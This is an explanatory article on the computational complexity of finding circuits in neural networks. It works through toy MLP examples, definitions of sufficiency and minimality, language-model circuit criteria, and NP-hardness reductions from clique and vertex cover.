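# The computational complexity of circuit discovery and other interpretability questions about neural networks

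## Networks, circuits and computational hardness

Computational complexity theory studies how much time and memory any algorithm needs to solve a given problem. Since 2020 a small group of researchers has applied it to interpretability, the effort to explain how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. They take a question that interpretability researchers already ask, such as which small part of a network produces a given behavior, and state it as an exact problem with a defined input and output, called a query. Then they either find a fast algorithm for the query or prove that a fast algorithm would disprove a conjecture most computer scientists believe. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) began with questions about which input features explain a decision. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and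 Katz, 2024) compared explanations of one input with explanations that hold for all inputs. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham studied queries about the network's internal parts in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (2024), and covered many more of them in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025).

### The multi-layer perceptron

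Most of the theorems concern the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), one of the oldest and simplest kinds of neural network. Adolfi and colleagues start with MLPs partly because transformers, the architecture behind large language models, contain them.

An MLP is a stack of layers, and each layer is a row of units called neurons. Every neuron holds one number, its activation. The first layer holds the input. A neuron in any later layer multiplies each activation in the layer before it by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called its bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function. In the hidden layers, those between input and output, the function is ReLU: relu(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. At the output a step function makes a decision out of the sum, giving 1 if the sum is at least 0 and 0 otherwise. In matrix form, with h₀ = x for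 the input,

hᵢ = fᵢ(hᵢ₋₁Wᵢ + bᵢ)

where Wᵢ holds the weights into layer i, bᵢ holds the biases, and fᵢ is ReLU everywhere except at the last layer. The weights and biases are rational numbers, so an algorithm can read them exactly, and the inputs are usually strings of 0s and 1s.

A network with three inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to show most of what follows:

a = relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
b = relu(x₂ + x₃ − 1)
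output = step(a + b − 1)

Neuron a has activation 1 when x₁ and x₂ are both 1, and 0 otherwise. Neuron b does the same for x₂ and x₃. The output is 1 when at least one of a and b is 1, so the network detects two neighboring 1s.

### Circuits, ablation and patching

A circuit is a subset of a network's components, with the connections among them, that a researcher proposes as the part responsible for some behavior. In the toy network, one possible circuit consists of the inputs, neuron a and the output, without neuron b. On the input (1, 1, 1), the whole network and the circuit running alone both give 1, so the circuit is sufficient for that input. On (0, 1, 1), the whole network still gives 1, through b, but the circuit gives 0.

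The word "circuit" comes from *Zoom In* by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), who spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons in image classifiers, chiefly InceptionV1. They found neurons that respond to curves, traced how earlier line and curve detectors feed them, and could read a curve-detection procedure from the weights. To check this, they built a replacement with weights set by hand, and it closely mimicked the original. Their circuits often had fewer than a dozen features. Later work on language models mostly uses coarser components, namely whole MLP layers and attention heads, which move information from one word to another in a transformer, but the complexity theorems use single neurons, as *Zoom In* did.

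To run a circuit without the rest of the network, one has to decide what the missing components contribute. Ablation removes a component or fixes its activation at some value, usually zero. In the toy network, ablating a flips the output from 1 to 0 on the input (1, 1, 0) but changes nothing on (1, 1, 1), because b has the same effect there. Critics object that zero is an arbitrary value, perhaps one the component never takes in normal operation, so the effect of ablating it reveals little about its usual role.

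Patching answers this objection by replacing a component's activation with a realistic value, the one it has on another input. The toy network outputs 0 on (0, 1, 0), but it outputs 1 if a's activation is replaced with the one from (1, 1, 0). Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) give a language example in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. A model should complete "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73. The experimenter runs the model on the same sentence with 1901 in place of 1973, then returns to the original sentence and feeds the activations from the 1901 run to every connection outside the proposed circuit. If the circuit still favors years after 1973, it carries the information the task needs.

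All this work rests on the circuit hypothesis, that a model carries out particular behaviors through small subnetworks. Shi and colleagues split it into three testable parts. The circuit should perform as well as the model, the model should lose the ability when the circuit is removed, and the circuit should contain no superfluous connections. They tested six published circuits. Two that programmers had built into a model by hand met all three criteria. Of the four that researchers had found in trained transformers, one met two criteria, one met one, and two met none, though all four were far from random subnetworks. The team could remove a fifth of the connections from two of these four with little effect. These results partly support the hypothesis. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) raises the further concern that the usual workflow averages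 over all examples of a task and returns one circuit, without checking that the model handles every example by the same mechanism.

### Why the search looked easy

Adolfi and colleagues list several practical reasons for finding circuits: safety work, finding vulnerabilities, pruning a network to reduce the compute it needs, editing what it does, and extracting what it has learned about its subject. A small circuit serves as a short explanation and shows an engineer where to intervene. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recalls that for decades the conventional wisdom was that networks were inscrutable black boxes.

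Yet researchers can observe a network's internals directly. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Olah compared his work with that of people who study brains, and thought his own much easier. He could record every neuron's response to millions of inputs without noise, read the strength of every connection, and switch off any neuron. Colleagues elsewhere could study the same network. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) likened the weights to the machine code of a compiled program, which one could in principle reverse-engineer line by line. But they cautioned that a large network has a long tail of small weights, which may matter and which nobody can practically inspect.

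In their 2024 paper, Adolfi and colleagues collected hopeful remarks like these from neuroscience, linguistics and AI, and called them folklore. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) had already given a reason to doubt them. In *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, they proved that, for abstract networks, finding the circuit behind a behavior stays hard even with a complete map of the network and full power to observe and perturb it. Someone who knows the facts about each component must still find the right combination of components, and a network of 1,000 neurons has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets.

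That last number looks like an argument for hardness, but it isn't one yet.

### Running time, and what a large search space does not prove

The worst-case running time of an algorithm is the largest number of steps it takes on any input of length n, as a function of n. Theorists call an algorithm efficient if this function is a polynomial, such as n² or n³. Exponential functions such as 2ⁿ grow much faster. At n = 50, n² is 2,500 while 2ⁿ is about 1.1 quadrillion. A machine that performs a billion steps a second would take 2.5 microseconds to perform n² steps and 13 days to perform 2ⁿ steps. At n = 100, the times are 10 microseconds and about 40 trillion years.

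P is the class of yes/no problems that some polynomial-time algorithm solves. Theorists prefer yes/no versions of problems because they are easier to compare. For example, they ask whether there is a circuit with at most u neurons instead of asking for the smallest circuit. Finding the smallest circuit would also answer the yes/no question, so if the yes/no version is hard, the search is hard too.

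Problems in P can have enormous numbers of candidate solutions. Suppose 50 towns need a power grid, every pair of towns has a price for a direct line, and the aim is to find the cheapest set of lines that connects them all. This is the minimum spanning tree problem. There are 50⁴⁸ possible trees, roughly 10⁸¹, far more than the 2⁵⁰ candidates above. Still, a very simple procedure finds the best one. It goes through the 1,225 possible lines from cheapest to most expensive and builds each line unless it would close a loop. This works because, however the towns are divided into two groups, a cheapest line between the groups always belongs to some optimal grid. The procedure therefore never has to undo a choice, and it examines only a tiny fraction of the candidates.

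Whether a problem is hard therefore depends on whether it has this kind of structure for an algorithm to use. To show that a circuit query is hard, one has to show that no such shortcut is likely to exist, which counting subsets of neurons cannot do.

### NP and reductions

In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog *Computational Complexity*, the theorist Lance Fortnow imagines a Facebook employee whose boss wants a clique of 300 users, meaning a group who are all friends with one another. Given a list of 300 names, the employee can check it by looking up 44,850 pairs. Finding such a list is much harder, because there are far too many groups to try and nobody knows a method that does significantly better than trying them all.

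Clique belongs to NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short, quickly checkable proofs (for Clique, the list of names). Every problem in P is also in NP. As of December 2026, nobody had proved whether the two classes are equal, and nearly every hardness result about circuits assumes that they differ. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in NP, which means a polynomial-time algorithm for it would make P equal to NP. An NP-hard problem that is also in NP is called NP-complete, and "complete" is defined the same way for other classes.

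Researchers prove such results with reductions, which efficiently translate one problem into another. Suppose we want to find k people, no two of whom are friends. We can build a graph that joins two people exactly when they are not friends. A clique of k people in this graph is a group of the kind we want, so any fast method for finding cliques also solves our problem. To prove that a circuit query is hard, one translates a problem already known to be hard into the circuit query, not the other way round.

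Many reductions start from 3-SAT. Its input is a list of conditions on three variables each, such as (x or y or not z) and (not x or y or w), and the question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies them all. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-found algorithm for 3-SAT that, for every constant c > 0, takes fewer than 2ᶜⁿ steps once the number of variables n is large enough, as Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026) that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory.

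NP-hardness also describes only the worst case. Fortnow points out that P and NP could differ even if existing solvers work well on the instances people care about.

### coNP, Σ₂ᵖ and counting

Some questions have short proofs of "no" instead. For example, do x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1 guarantee that the toy network outputs 1, whatever x₃ is? Trying both values of x₃ shows that they do. With 50 free inputs, confirming a "yes" this way would mean checking 2⁵⁰ cases, but a single counterexample would prove the answer is "no". Problems of this kind make up the class coNP, and Barceló and colleagues proved that this question is coNP-complete for MLPs.

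Σ₂ᵖ combines the two patterns. Its problems have the form "is there an x such that, for every y, a quick check passes?" For example, is there a truth value of x that makes (x or y) and (x or not y) true for both values of y? Setting x to true works. In larger cases, even someone given the right x cannot quickly confirm it, because they must rule out every y that would fail the check. Σ₂ᵖ amounts to NP with an added device that answers any NP question instantly, and theorists believe it is strictly larger than NP. The question "is there a circuit of at most u neurons that agrees with the network on every possible input?" has this form. The class Π₂ᵖ reverses the order and asks whether, for every y, there is an x that passes the check.

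#P is the class of counting problems, in which the task is to find how many solutions exist. For example, the formula "x or y or z" has seven satisfying assignments out of eight. Counting solutions can be much harder than finding one. Suppose some inputs of a perceptron, an MLP with no hidden layers, are fixed. One can check whether any setting of the remaining inputs produces a 1 by switching on only those with positive weights and computing the output. Counting the settings that produce a 1 is #P-complete, as Barceló and colleagues note.

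### Settling for an approximate answer

If the smallest circuit is too hard to find, a slightly larger one might be good enough. An additive approximation guarantees a solution within a fixed distance c of the best. The standard example is coloring a map so that no two neighboring countries share a color. A fast algorithm can color any map with four colors, but deciding whether three are enough is NP-complete. Maps that need only one or two colors are easy to recognize, so a fast algorithm can always get within one color of the minimum.

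A multiplicative approximation guarantees a solution within a fixed factor of the optimum. Suppose a town wants guards at its junctions so that every street has a guard at one end at least (the vertex cover problem). A simple algorithm picks a street with no guard at either end, posts guards at both ends, and repeats until every street is guarded. The picked streets share no junctions, so any valid plan needs a separate guard for each, and the algorithm uses at most twice the minimum number of guards. Some NP-hard problems allow closer approximations. In the traveling salesman problem with cities on a flat map, for any percentage chosen in advance, there is a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a tour within that percentage of the shortest, with longer running times for smaller percentages. Such a family of algorithms is called a polynomial-time approximation scheme, or PTAS.

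Adolfi and colleagues also consider three kinds of algorithm that are not guaranteed to be both fast and correct. The first is always fast and gives the right answer on all but a few inputs. The second is always fast and has a high probability of being right on each input, like the usual randomized tests for prime numbers. The third is always right and has a high probability of being fast.

### Confining the difficulty to a parameter

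Large inputs are sometimes manageable because some other quantity stays small. Suppose the town has only k guards. Every street needs a guard at one of its two ends, so an algorithm can pick an unguarded street, try each end in turn, and repeat until every street is guarded or the guards run out. This makes at most 2ᵏ branches, each needing little more than a pass through the street map. With ten guards, that is at most 1,024 branches, whether the town has a hundred streets or a million. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) for the parameter k if some algorithm solves it in time f(k) times a polynomial in the input size. The function f can grow arbitrarily fast, but it depends only on k.

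Nobody has managed this for clique. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten people from 1,000, and in every known algorithm the exponent on the number of people rises with the size of the clique. Clique is W[1]-hard for the parameter k, so it is not fixed-parameter tractable unless the classes FPT and W[1] are equal, which few theorists expect. The standard problem for the next class up, W[2], is to choose k people so that everybody else is a friend of at least one of them.

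The parameter in a circuit query might be the number of layers, the largest weight or the size of the circuit. The same query can be fixed-parameter tractable for one parameter and W[1]-hard for another.

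## Exact statements of the circuit discovery problem

The request "find the circuit behind this behavior" becomes a query only once it specifies which inputs the circuit has to handle, how large it may be, and what counts as an answer. Each choice gives a different problem, and the answers are useful for different things.

### A template for queries

Adolfi and colleagues generate their queries from a single template. The input is a network M, sometimes with an input vector x or a size limit u, and the output is a circuit C with a required property. The basic property is sufficiency, which means C(x) = M(x). Each query also specifies coverage and size.

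Coverage is local if the equation must hold for one given input or a finite list of them, and global if it must hold for every possible input. In the toy network, neuron a detects 1s in the first two positions and neuron b detects 1s in the last two. Every circuit in it keeps the inputs and the output, so we can identify each circuit by its hidden neurons. On the input (1, 1, 1), {a} and {b} are each sufficient. Only {a, b} is globally sufficient, because (1, 1, 0) activates a alone and (0, 1, 1) activates b alone.

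Size can be bounded, unbounded or optimal. The unbounded query is trivial for plain sufficiency, since the whole network is a sufficient circuit of itself. It becomes interesting only with a further property, such as having no superfluous parts. The optimal version asks for a minimum circuit. With the blanks filled in, the bounded local query reads:

- Given: an MLP M, an input x and a whole number u.
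- Find: a circuit C of at most u neurons with C(x) = M(x), or report that none exists.

The global version omits x from the first line and adds "for every x" to the second. This moves the problem from NP to Σ₂ᵖ.

The same property can also define four different tasks. On (1, 1, 1), a decision task might be to determine whether one hidden neuron is enough, and the answer is yes. The search task is to find such a circuit, and either {a} or {b} is correct. The optimization task is to find a smallest sufficient circuit. The counting task is to find the number of sufficient circuits, which is three here: {a}, {b} and {a, b}. Solving the decision task for different sizes also gives the size of the smallest circuit. In a network of 1,000 neurons, this takes about ten yes/no questions, because each answer halves the range of possible sizes.

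Adolfi and colleagues study counting because a heuristic is more likely to find a kind of circuit that is abundant. A drawback of abundance is that circuits such as {a} and {b} can be competing explanations of the same output, and the query includes no criterion for choosing between them.

### What each kind of circuit is good for

Other queries replace sufficiency with a different property. In an ablation query, the goal is to find neurons whose removal changes the network's output. For the toy network on (1, 1, 1), the answer is both a and b. In a clamping query, the goal is to find neurons that change the output when held at a chosen value, as a does on (0, 1, 0) when held at 1. In a patching query, the goal is to find neurons whose activations, when copied from a run on an input y, make the network give y's output on every input in a list.

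A necessary circuit is a set of neurons that overlaps with every sufficient circuit. Adolfi and colleagues informally describe it as the neurons that all minimal sufficient circuits share, but their formal definition is looser. On the input (1, 1, 1), the minimal sufficient circuits {a} and {b} share no hidden neuron, but {a, b} is still necessary under the formal definition because it overlaps with every sufficient circuit.

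The robustness query is to decide, given a set H of neurons and a number k, whether the output stays the same whichever k or fewer neurons in H are removed. For H = {a, b} and the input (1, 1, 1), the answer is yes for k = 1 and no for k = 2. Gnostic neurons, which neuroscientists also call grandmother neurons, reach some activation threshold on every input in one list and stay below it on every input in another. With a threshold of 1, neuron a separates the inputs that start with two 1s from all the others.

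Adolfi and colleagues match each kind of circuit with its "affordances", the things its owner can do with it:

| Kind of circuit | What it describes | What its owner can predict or control |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum sufficient circuit | The shortest list of neurons that produce the behavior alone | Run the circuit in place of the network; removing any neuron breaks the circuit |
| Quasi-minimal sufficient circuit | Neurons that produce the behavior alone, with one known breaking point | Removing the breaking point breaks the circuit |
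| Necessary circuit | Candidates for the key subcomputations | Removing it breaks every sufficient circuit |
| Ablation or clamping set | Neurons the network needs in its current configuration | Removing or clamping them changes the network's output |
| Robust set | How much redundancy supports the behavior | Removing any few of its neurons, up to the limit, changes nothing |
| Patched circuit | Neurons that drive the behavior in a given context | Patching them steers the output on the chosen inputs |
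| Quasi-minimal patched circuit | The same, with one known breaking point | Undoing the patch at the breaking point undoes the effect |
| Gnostic neurons | Neurons that respond to a concept | Edit the concept or guide synthesis |

A network can keep its behavior after a sufficient circuit is destroyed. On (1, 1, 1), removing a destroys the sufficient circuit {a}, but the network still produces the same output through b. Someone who wants to switch a behavior off therefore needs an ablation set or a necessary circuit, though a sufficient circuit is the right choice for a short explanation.

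### Four grades of minimality

Most people who ask for a circuit want a small one, but "small" has several meanings. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four. Their definitions work with any test of faithfulness, whether it demands exact equality or allows some error. In each case the circuit must pass the test, and in addition:

- it is quasi-minimal if removing some known component makes it fail;
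- it is locally minimal if removing any single component makes it fail;
- it is subset-minimal if removing any set of components makes it fail, however many are in the set;
- it is minimum if no circuit with fewer components passes. (Hadad and colleagues call this "cardinally minimal".)

They illustrate the grades with a network that has two input bits, x₁ and x₂, and six nodes:

v₁ = x₂
v₂ = v₃ = x₁
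v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂
v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0

The symbol ⊕ means XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1, so two equal bits cancel. The output is the XOR of all six nodes. Since v₂ cancels v₃, v₄ cancels v₅, and v₆ is always 0, the output is x₂. A circuit is faithful here if the XOR of its nodes equals x₂ for all four inputs.

| Circuit | Output | Output after removals | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
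| {v₁, …, v₆} | x₂ | without v₁: 0; without v₆: x₂ | quasi-minimal |
| {v₁, …, v₅} | x₂ ⊕ x₁ ⊕ x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂ | without v₁: 0; without v₂ or v₃: x₁ ⊕ x₂; without v₄ or v₅: x₁; without both v₂ and v₃: x₂ | locally minimal |
| {v₁, v₂, v₃} | x₂ ⊕ x₁ ⊕ x₁ = x₂ | without v₁: 0; without v₂ or v₃: x₁ ⊕ x₂; without both: x₂ | locally minimal |
| {v₂, v₄} | x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂ | v₂ alone: x₁; v₄ alone: x₁ ⊕ x₂; neither: 0 | subset-minimal |
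| {v₁} | x₂ | without v₁: 0 | minimum |

Hadad and colleagues present {v₁, …, v₅} as a circuit that is quasi-minimal but satisfies no stronger form of minimality. It is quasi-minimal, since removing v₁ leaves 0, but removing any other single node also breaks it, so by their definition it is locally minimal too. The full network is a correct example, because it is quasi-minimal but v₆ can be removed without any effect. It also shows that quasi-minimality is a weak property, since a circuit can have it without leaving out any part of the network.

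Of the network's 64 subsets of nodes, 16 compute x₂. All 16 are quasi-minimal, and the eight without v₆ are locally minimal. Five are subset-minimal, namely {v₁} and the four pairs that combine v₂ or v₃ with v₄ or v₅. Of these, only {v₁} is minimum.

A locally minimal circuit can fail to be subset-minimal because adding a node can make a faithful circuit unfaithful. For example, {v₁} computes x₂, {v₁, v₂} does not, and {v₁, v₂, v₃} does again. Hadad and colleagues call a test of faithfulness monotonic if a circuit that passes keeps passing as components are added. Under a monotonic test, every locally minimal circuit is subset-minimal. Suppose C is locally minimal but some smaller circuit inside it passes. Adding back all but one of the missing components gives a circuit that still passes, so that one component could have been removed from C, which contradicts local minimality.

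The same problem arises without XOR. Hadad and colleagues give a second network that computes relu(x) − relu(x) + x for x between 0 and 1, with one hidden node for each term. Removing the two nodes that cancel leaves the output unchanged, even though removing any single node changes it.

### The older criteria from language models

Researchers working on language models already had three criteria for a good circuit, which *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) lists as faithfulness, completeness and minimality. *Interpretability in the Wild*, by Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), defines them formally. The language model GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and the paper traces this behavior to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads.

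Their score F measures how strongly a model or circuit prefers the right name to the wrong one, averaged over many such sentences. To take a head out, they replaced its activation with its average over similar sentences that contain three unrelated names. With M for the model, C for the circuit and C∖K for the circuit without the components in K, the criteria are:

- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
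- Completeness: for every subset K of C, |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small.
- Minimality: for every component v of C, there is a set K of other components of C for which |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

Faithfulness in this sense resembles local sufficiency, but it compares average scores. Suppose the model scores 4 and 2 on two sentences and a circuit scores 7 and −1. Both average 3, even though the circuit picks the wrong name in the second sentence. This circuit would fail the queries of Adolfi and colleagues. The average score of the circuit in GPT-2 small was within 0.46 of the model's 3.56, so the circuit recovered 87 percent of the model's score.

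Completeness addresses redundancy. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, joined by an OR, so that either is enough. C₁ is faithful, but it is only half of the mechanism. Setting K = C₁ shows that C₁ is incomplete, because removing C₁ leaves nothing of the circuit while the model still works through C₂. GPT-2 small has similar redundancy. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the heads that normally copy the name to the output, the score fell by only 5 percent because backup heads took over.

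A full test of completeness would try every subset K, but 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested only some of them. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small differences. A greedy search for bad cases found sets with a difference of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's entire score, so the circuit failed the hardest version of the test. Faithfulness alone would have been a poor guide to completeness. A simpler circuit without the backup heads came within 0.1 of the model's score, closer than the full circuit, yet tests on random subsets were enough to show that it was incomplete.

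Minimality here matches none of the four grades. In the OR example, C₁ ∪ C₂ counts as minimal because, once K = C₂ is removed, removing a component v of C₁ destroys the behavior. If K isn't removed first, removing any single component has no effect, so C₁ ∪ C₂ isn't even quasi-minimal. A search for a small sufficient circuit should drop C₂, although completeness requires keeping it.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe this conflict in terms of logic gates. They consider Wang and colleagues' completeness score unreliable when researchers sample too few subsets, and they use a simpler test from earlier work, close to an ablation query, which checks that removing the circuit does a lot of damage to the model. They argue that the smallest faithful circuit needs every input of each AND gate but only one input of each OR gate. The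 smallest complete circuit needs only one input of each AND gate, because cutting one disables the gate, but every input of each OR gate, because the gate works until all of them are cut. Where inputs add up, both circuits need all of them. The analysis assumes that each gate feeds the output directly, so it is less certain for gates deep inside a model.

### Counterexamples

In a post from the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars Program, Niels and Iván showed that the older criteria can also give odd results. In their main example, the output is the sum of three nodes, and removing a node sets its value to zero. Node A performs the task perfectly by itself. The other two always output −1 and +1, so they cancel when both are present and ruin the result when only one is.

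The circuit {A, −1, +1} is faithful and complete, and it is minimal because removing any one node makes it fail. But its subset {A} also has all three properties and is a third of the size. Like {v₁, v₂, v₃} in the XOR network, {A, −1, +1} is therefore locally minimal but not subset-minimal.

The circuit {A, −1} cannot perform the task, yet it counts as minimal because removing −1 repairs the circuit and so changes the score a great deal. It is also incomplete, and removing −1 makes it complete. This happens because completeness includes faithfulness as the case where K is empty, so a harmful component makes a circuit incomplete.

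Ablating with zeros causes part of the problem. If a removed node kept its average value, as in Wang and colleagues' experiments, a node that always outputs −1 would still output −1, and every circuit containing A would work. But averaging doesn't help when the canceling nodes vary with the input. In relu(x) − relu(x) + x, replacing one of the canceling nodes with its average still spoils the output, and replacing both still leaves it intact. Real models also have components with opposing effects. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found some heads that make the correct name less likely and others that make it more likely.

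Whether a circuit is minimal also depends on how finely the network is divided. If the parts contributing −1 and +1 form a single node, that node always contributes 0, so it can be removed and the three-part circuit is no longer minimal. Splitting the node in two makes the same computation minimal again, although one would expect a finer division to reveal more removable parts.

Niels and Iván recommend testing the removal of every subset of components instead of single components. For sufficient circuits, this amounts to requiring subset-minimality, which rules out {A, −1, +1}. But doing this by brute force means checking the 67 million subsets that Wang and colleagues could not check.

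## Finding the smallest sufficient circuit

Even the bounded local query, which asks for a sufficient circuit of at most u neurons on a single input x, is NP-complete. Adolfi and colleagues proved NP-hardness in 2024 with two reductions, one from the clique problem and one from vertex cover, because each also yields a result that the other doesn't.

The problem is in NP because one can check a proposed circuit in polynomial time by counting its neurons, running it and the network once each on x, and comparing the outputs. Proving NP-hardness is more difficult than showing membership because it requires a reduction.

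### From cliques to circuits

The translation starts from a graph, with vertices joined by edges, and the size k of the clique to be found. It builds an MLP with four layers:

- one input neuron;
- one neuron for each vertex, with bias 0 and a weight of 1 from the input neuron;
- one neuron for each edge, with bias −1 and a weight of 1 from each of the edge's two endpoints;
- one output neuron, with a weight of 1 from every edge neuron and bias −(k(k−1)/2 − 1).

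All other weights are 0, and the input x is a single 1. An edge neuron computes relu(first endpoint + second endpoint − 1), so it is active only if both endpoints are. The k(k−1)/2 in the output bias is the number of edges in a clique of size k. In these proofs the output is 1 only if the final sum is above 0, which takes at least k(k−1)/2 active edge neurons. The size limit for the circuit is u = k(k−1)/2 + k + 2.

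An example graph has vertices A to E and edges AB, BC, CA, CD and DE, with k = 3. The network has 1 + 5 + 5 + 1 = 12 neurons, the output bias is −2, and the limit is 3 + 3 + 2 = 8. Vertices A, B and C form a triangle, which is a clique of size 3. The table compares the whole network with the circuit for this triangle and with a circuit built from a different set of three edges.

| | Whole network | Triangle AB, BC, CA | Path BC, CD, DE |
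|---|---|---|---|
| Input neuron | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vertex neurons | five, each 1 | A, B, C, each 1 | B, C, D, E, each 1 |
| Edge neurons | five, each 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | three, each 1 | three, each 1 |
| Sum at the output | 5 − 2 = 3 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| Output | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Number of neurons | 12 | 8 | 9 |

Both circuits are sufficient, but only the triangle meets the limit. Three vertices have only three pairs, so three edges that touch only three vertices must form a triangle. Any other three edges touch at least four vertices, so their circuit has at least 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 neurons. Of the ten ways to choose three of the five edges, one gives a circuit of 8 neurons, five give 9, and four give 10.

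Each of these ten circuits needs all of its neurons, so all ten are subset-minimal, but only one is minimum. Starting with the whole network and deleting neurons one at a time for as long as the output stays at 1 leads to one of the ten, and the order of deletion determines which. Deleting the neuron for AB first rules out the smallest circuit.

### Why the translation is correct

A reduction has to preserve the answer in both directions.

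Suppose the graph has a clique of size k. The input and output neurons, the k vertex neurons of the clique and the k(k−1)/2 edge neurons between them form a circuit of size exactly u. Each of these edge neurons has both endpoints in the circuit, so its activation is 1. The sum at the output is k(k−1)/2 − (k(k−1)/2 − 1) = 1, so the circuit outputs 1, as the network does.

Now suppose some circuit of at most u neurons outputs 1. It contains the input and output neurons, and it needs at least k(k−1)/2 active edge neurons, each with both endpoints present. Since v vertices have at most v(v−1)/2 edges among them, the circuit also needs at least k vertex neurons. These minimums add up to u, so the circuit contains exactly k vertex neurons and k(k−1)/2 edge neurons. With that many edges among k vertices, every pair is joined, so the vertices form a clique.

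A graph with fewer than k(k−1)/2 edges has too few to contain a clique of size k, so the translator can answer "no" without building a network. This case needs separate treatment because the whole network would output 0, and a tiny circuit could match it even though there is no clique.

The translation is fast because a graph with n vertices has at most n(n−1)/2 edges, and the network has one neuron for each vertex and edge, plus two more. In Fortnow's example, the question of whether a clique of 300 Facebook users exists becomes the question of whether a circuit of 45,152 neurons exists. Since clique is NP-hard, the circuit query is too.

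Every weight in this network is 0 or 1 and the role of each neuron is known from the start, so the only difficulty is choosing which neurons to keep. The network has only four layers, so the problem is hard even for shallow networks.

### Exact answers without trying every subset

In the 12-neuron network, 1,024 subsets contain the input and output neurons, but a few lines of counting ruled out every circuit with fewer than eight neurons without testing each subset. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which describes a way to train a model further so that the circuit for a behavior shrinks, argues for small circuits partly because exact search takes so much computation. It says that proving no smaller circuit suffices requires testing every subset, or 8,192 subsets for a circuit of 13 edges and 2⁴⁰⁰ for one of 400. Brute force does require that many tests, but NP-completeness concerns the worst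 case, and particular networks may still have short proofs.

Adolfi and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper that membership in NP has a practical benefit. Every problem in NP translates efficiently into SAT, the general form of 3-SAT, and programmers have spent decades improving SAT solvers. For the network above, each neuron could have a variable that is true if the circuit contains that neuron. The formula would require that an edge neuron counts only if both its endpoints are present, that at least three edge neurons count, and that at most eight variables are true. A general network also needs variables for the binary digits of its activations. The solver gives an exact answer if it runs to completion, though this may take exponential time.

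Hadad and colleagues find small circuits another way, using a duality between circuits and "blocking" sets, which are sets of components whose removal makes the network fail the faithfulness test. If the test is monotonic, a circuit passes exactly when it overlaps every blocking set. A circuit that doesn't overlap some blocking set is contained in what remains after that set is removed. What remains fails the test, so by monotonicity the circuit fails too. Conversely, if a circuit fails, the components outside it form a blocking set that it doesn't overlap.

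In the example, vertex C alone is a blocking set, since only the edge neurons for AB and DE stay active without it. Any three edge neurons also form a blocking set, because removing them leaves two. Every sufficient circuit must therefore contain C and at least three edge neurons. Small blocking sets like these give a lower limit on circuit size, and a sufficient circuit of exactly that size is minimum. But a network can have exponentially many blocking sets, and finding the smallest set of components that includes at least one from each is itself an NP-hard problem, called hitting set.

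### Vertex cover and approximation schemes

An engineer might accept a circuit one percent larger than the smallest sufficient one. To find out whether this tolerance makes the search easier, Adolfi and colleagues used the vertex cover problem, which involves posting guards at a town's junctions.

The second network has five layers. The first is the input neuron. The second has a neuron for each junction, which computes NOT as relu(1 − z), turning 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. The third has an AND neuron for each street, which is active only if the neurons for both of its junctions are active. The fourth has a NOT neuron for each AND neuron. The fifth is the output neuron, which has activation 1 only if all the street NOT neurons do. On the input 1, the junction and AND neurons have activation 0, so the street NOT neurons and the output have activation 1.

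A sufficient circuit must keep the NOT neuron of every street. Adolfi and colleagues also require circuits to be connected end to end, so the circuit must include each street's AND neuron and at least one of its two junction neurons. The junctions in the circuit therefore form a vertex cover. The circuit has two neurons for each street, one for each guard, and two others. If we read the earlier graph as a town, the triangle needs two guards and street DE needs a third. The network has 17 neurons, and its smallest sufficient circuit has 15.

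The proof depends heavily on the rule about connections. Every junction neuron has activation 0 on this input, so removing one changes no other activation. Without the rule, a circuit could contain neurons that are cut off from the input. It could then keep a single path through the network and drop all the other junction neurons, even if the remaining junction didn't cover every street.

A simpler network, which is in neither paper, avoids the problem. Each junction has a neuron that copies the input, and each street has its own output neuron, which outputs 1 if at least one of its two junction neurons is active. The definition of an MLP allows several outputs, and a circuit must keep them all. For a circuit to output 1 for every street, its junction neurons must form a vertex cover.

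Either network is enough to rule out a PTAS. Suppose no junction has more than four streets and the smallest cover has k guards. Each guard covers at most four streets, so there are at most 4k streets. The smallest circuit in the five-layer network therefore has at most 2 × 4k + k + 2 neurons, which is no more than 11k. An algorithm that comes within 1 percent of this minimum adds at most 0.11k neurons. Every circuit must contain all the street neurons, so the extra neurons are all junction neurons, and the algorithm has found a cover within 11 percent of the smallest. Similarly, an error of 0.1 percent for circuits becomes at most 1.1 percent for covers.

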